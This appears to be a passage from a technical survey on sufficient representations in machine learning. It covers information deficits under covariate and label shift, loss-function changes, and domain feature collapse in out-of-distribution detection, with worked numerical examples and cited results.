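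*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that deleting or masking the other words can produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Training does little to control a model's output on such inputs, so a poor score may reflect the strange format rather than missing information. *Noiser* (2025) uses a softer test that keeps every word in place but randomly masks parts of each word's vector according to the word's importance. This avoids treating all the words in a passage as equally important, but partly masked vectors are probably unfamiliar to the model too.

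Another option is to train a new predictor on passages, so that short inputs are no longer unfamiliar, and compare it with one trained on full texts. This comparison measures usable information. Zhang and colleagues did this in the tweet test described earlier, using the offensive words as the passage and training on the recorded labels. To test an explanation of a particular model, one would train both predictors on that model's outputs instead.

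Retraining has its own problem, similar to leakage in concept scores. Suppose the extraction method first classifies the review, then extracts the word "the" if the review is positive and "a" if it is negative. A new predictor would learn this code and recover the class perfectly from a meaningless word. The original model would not, since neither word is evidence of a good or bad review. If passages pass the retrained test but fail the original one, reading some of them can help tell whether the cause is a hidden code or an unfamiliar format.

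## Checking again when the data or the task change

A representation is sufficient relative to a particular joint distribution of inputs and labels, so one that passed every test on last year's data can fail on this year's, depending on what has changed.

### When only the frequency of inputs changes

If p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays fixed, which statisticians call covariate shift, an exact merging stays exact on the inputs that the old data covered. All inputs in a cell have the same label distribution, so their average doesn't depend on how they are weighted. In the running example, the cell {c,d} predicts 0.55 whether c is as common as d or a thousand times as common.

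An inexact merging has no such protection. The low merging puts c and d (probability 0.55 of label 1) in one cell with e and f (0.10). If c and d together become nine times as common as e and f together, the cell's probability of label 1 rises from 0.325 to 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.505, so the best guess changes from 0 to 1.

| Within the cell {c,d,e,f} | Equal weights | Nine to one |
|---|---|---|
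| Probability of label 1 | 0.325 | 0.505 |
| Error rate, best rule that sees X | 27.5% | 41.5% |
| Error rate, best rule that sees T | 32.5% | 49.5% |
| Error rate, old rule (always guess 0) | 32.5% | 50.5% |
| Information deficit | 0.179 bits | 0.060 bits |
| Extra log loss of the old forecast, 0.325 | 0.179 bits | 0.159 bits |

Refitting the rule to the new frequencies gains only one percentage point. The merging itself now loses eight points instead of five, even though the deficit has fallen by two thirds.

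*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) splits the extra log loss on new data into the deficit under the new distribution, here about 0.06 bits, and the divergence between the cell's new label distribution and the old forecast, here about 0.10 bits. Refitting the forecast removes the divergence, but only a finer representation can remove the deficit.

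Tavakoli and Bose bound the deficit in advance. If p(y|x) stays fixed and no input becomes more than ρ times as common as before, the new deficit is at most ρ times the old one. The proof keeps the old forecasts, so each input's extra loss stays the same and its weight grows by a factor of at most ρ. The bound therefore holds even if nothing is refitted. In the example, ρ is 1.8, which gives a limit of 0.322 bits within the cell.

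The bound can be nearly tight. In the earlier cell of 100 inputs, one rare patient had the opposite diagnosis from the other 99, and the deficit was 0.037 bits. If that patient becomes as common as the other 99 combined, ρ is 50 and the bound is 1.85 bits. The old forecast then loses 1.80 bits, and refitting it reduces the loss to 0.71 bits.

### Inputs that the old data never contained

For an input that never occurred before, ρ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a seventh input, g, has probability 0.10 of label 1, and T sends it to the same cell as a and b. T is sufficient as long as g never occurs. When g does occur, the rule guesses 1 and is wrong 90% of the time.

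Merging can also help with new inputs. Suppose one region's data contain only the inputs a, c and e, and another's only b, d and f. Training on the full inputs from the first region doesn't show what to predict in the second. If T merges the pairs {a,b}, {c,d} and {e,f}, each pair occurs in both regions, and a rule learned from the merged inputs in the first region can be used unchanged in the second.

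*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) proves that this pattern is general. The proof assumes that each input has the same best prediction in every region and that every region contains all the best predictions. A rule fitted perfectly to T in one region is then guaranteed to be optimal in the others if and only if some single rule on T does as well as the best rule on X in every region, and the same values of T occur in every region.

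Someone still has to know that b belongs with a. Ruan and colleagues also prove that without any knowledge of the new region, no method of choosing T reliably beats a constant T. For every new region where the chosen T does better, there are many where it does worse. In practice, they get this knowledge from captions, since a photograph and a sketch of a dog tend to have similar captions. Training with this idea improved CLIP's representations on DomainBed, a benchmark for such shifts.

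*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) recommends keeping only the label's Markov blanket, the variables that make all the others irrelevant to predicting it. The best predictor does not use the other variables, so dropping them loses nothing needed to predict the label. A predictor fitted to limited data may still use them, and it becomes less accurate when their distribution changes.

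### When p(y|x) itself changes

If the label distributions change, an exact merging can stop being exact. Suppose the probability of label 1 falls from 0.95 to 0.40 for b but stays at 0.95 for a. The probability for the cell {a,b} is now 0.675, so the best guess is 1 for both, although 0 is more likely for b. The overall error rate is 3.3 points higher than with the full input, and the deficit is 0.094 bits. If the probability falls to 0.40 for both a and b, T is still sufficient, and only the cell's forecast needs updating.

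Keeping the full input does not protect against a change in p(y|x). A model that exactly fits the old data forecasts 0.95 for b and loses 1.65 bits on each new case of b. Federici and colleagues prove a lower limit on the sum of the losses on old and new data. For b, this limit is 0.56 bits if the two datasets are equally large, and a forecast of 0.675 achieves it.

Discarding information can reduce the harm from a change in the data. Suppose one cue agrees with a balanced label 75% of the time in both the old and new data, while a second, independent cue agrees 90% of the time in the old data and 10% in the new. A rule fitted to the old data using both cues follows the second, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. If the representation keeps only the first cue, accuracy is 75% on both.

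The information bottleneck would instead keep the second cue, because that cue has more information about the old label. Federici and colleagues point out that the method uses no evidence about which features are stable. One alternative is to collect data from several environments E and look for a T with I(Y;E|T) = 0, meaning that the same forecasts are right in all of them. This works only if the observed environments differ in the ways that future data will.

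The same quantity appears when one representation is used for several datasets. Tavakoli and Bose prove that if the input reveals which dataset E it came from, the deficit on the pooled data is the average deficit within each dataset plus I(Y;E|T). Suppose a, c and d come from one hospital and b, e and f from another. The low merging has zero deficit within each hospital, but its deficit on the pooled data is 0.119 bits, all from I(Y;E|T).

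Pooling the four image datasets and matching their labels by position made the same label mean a digit in one dataset and an object in another. The frozen network's estimated deficit rose from 0.009 to 0.039 nats on MNIST and from 0.011 to 0.084 on STL-10, but fell slightly on SVHN. As described earlier, these estimates are too low when the predictor on X is poor.

### When the loss function or the label changes

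The task can also change while the data stay the same. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, studies networks trained to classify and then reused to predict probabilities. The data came from the sign-and-level distribution described earlier, now with ten levels. Sevetlidis trained an encoder to classify through a single noisy number, then froze the encoder and trained a new network to predict probabilities from that number.

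| Method | Accuracy | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the full input for log loss | 74.9% | 0.499 |
| Frozen classification encoder, new predictor | 74.9% | 0.516 |
| Same encoder, retrained for log loss | 74.9% | 0.500 |
| Sign only, best possible forecast | 75.0% | 0.562 |

The loss of information does not show up in accuracy. The frozen encoder kept more than the sign because its training rewarded accurate predictions but did not require the coarsest representation. Retraining the encoder recovered nearly everything that was lost, because the level was still in the input.

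Sevetlidis also used CIFAR-10H, which records the labels that different people gave to the same photographs. A forecast based only on each image's majority label loses 0.095 nats compared with one based on the full distribution of people's answers, and 0.497 nats on the most ambiguous tenth of the images. For trained networks, the log loss was 0.936 nats with a frozen encoder trained on majority labels and 0.769 with one trained on the full distributions. This comparison is harder to interpret because the second encoder was also more accurate (76.5% against 70.1%).

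Changing the label can cause a bigger problem than changing the loss function. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove an extreme case. If the training task depends on one part of the input and the later label depends on an independent part, the coarsest sufficient representation for the training task contains no information about the later label.

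### Networks trained on a single domain

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to a safety problem. A classifier of colon tissue should detect images whose true label is not among its classes, such as chest X-rays. This requires features that show what kind of image it has received. But every training image is a tissue slide, so those features never help to choose between the classes.

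Their theorem treats the input as two independent parts, domain features and class features, with the class features determining the label. If a representation is sufficient and minimises the bottleneck objective, it contains no information about the domain features, because the coarsest sufficient representation is then a copy of the label, which depends only on the class features.

The paper calls this collapse inevitable in supervised learning, but the theorem assumes full compression. Ordinary training does not penalize the size of the representation, and the classification encoders above kept more information than they needed. The theorem also applies to information measured on the training data, where the domain never varies, so it does not establish how a network responds to images from other domains.

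The experiments used 11 narrow datasets, including butterflies, satellite images and tissue slides, and held out a third of each dataset's classes as unseen classes from the same domain. Images from other domains came from eight datasets, such as MNIST digits and chest X-rays. The score is the false-positive rate of a detector set to a 95% true-positive rate, so 0% is perfect and guessing gives 95%. The reported scores are averages for a fine-tuned ResNet-50 over ten of the datasets.

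| Detector | Unseen classes, same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Distance to class averages, fine-tuned features | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned features | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, pretrained features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours in fine-tuned features | 64.3% | 2.5% |

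For the colon classifier, the first detector scored an average of 53.0% across all eight datasets of images from other domains. Its score on MNIST was 38.2%, although the paper's abstract gives 53.0% as the MNIST score.

The proposed remedy is a domain filter that uses a second network, DINOv2, pretrained on varied images and kept frozen. The filter measures the distance in DINOv2's feature space from a new image to its nearest neighbours among the training images. If this distance is greater than that of 99% of the training images, the filter rejects the image. Otherwise the image goes to a detector that uses the fine-tuned network. This almost eliminates the failures on other domains, but detection of unseen classes remains poor.

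The filter depends on clean training data. A dataset of rock photographs included what looks like a marble countertop, and outliers like this pushed the threshold so high that the score on other domains was 52.5%. Rejecting 2% of the training images instead of 1% lowered the score to 27.9%, but the filter also rejected more rocks.

These results show that the usual detectors fail, which is some evidence, but not proof, that the features have lost the domain information. On kidney tissue, a detector using the highest class probability scored 76.6% on other domains, while one using the distance to class averages scored 3.8% with the same network (lower is better). The features therefore contained the information, but the first detector didn't use it. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the information directly and that a detector can perform poorly even when the features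 contain plenty of it.

### A certificate for new data

Tavakoli and Bose apply their earlier bound to the case where a frozen representation F is reused on a new distribution P′. Let ε′ be the deficit of F under P′. For every compression weight λ, retraining only the small compressor on top of F brings the bottleneck objective within Φ(ε′) of the best possible on P′.

The old deficit does not appear in this guarantee, so one has to measure ε′ again. The held-out comparison described earlier can do this, but it needs labelled examples from P′. New data, where people most need the check, usually come with few labels. This weakens the predictor on the raw input and makes the estimate of ε′ too low.

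If only the frequencies of inputs have changed, the bound ε′ ≤ ρε can be applied without new labels. Unlabelled inputs can be used to estimate ρ. The bound also requires p(y|x) to be unchanged, which unlabelled inputs cannot confirm.

Φ is as loose here as in the earlier bound. For the frozen MNIST network, an estimated deficit of 0.009 nats gives Φ = 0.39 nats, over three times the network's whole log loss of 0.116. Tavakoli and Bose did not test the certificate on a frozen network moved to a new dataset.

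### A coarser representation for one task or a finer one for later tasks

In the running example, keeping all three pairs apart takes 0.667 bits per input more than keeping only the two cells needed to guess the label. This small addition is worthwhile if the loss function might change, but it doesn't help with a new label that separates a from b, which needs the remaining bit. As the first section explained, any representation that discards information fails for some label, so a finer representation helps only with later tasks that we can at least roughly foresee.

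Besides taking more storage, a finer representation gives a predictor more probabilities to estimate. The predictor may also come to rely on features like the second cue above, whose relation to the label later reverses.

If the original inputs are kept, choosing the coarse representation is reversible, and Sevetlidis's retrained encoder shows that starting with the coarse one can do little harm. The domain filter instead keeps a general representation beside the specialised one and uses each for a different question. If the originals will be deleted, it is safer to keep every distinction that a plausible later label or loss function would need, and to save some labelled originals from each period so that someone can measure the deficit again.
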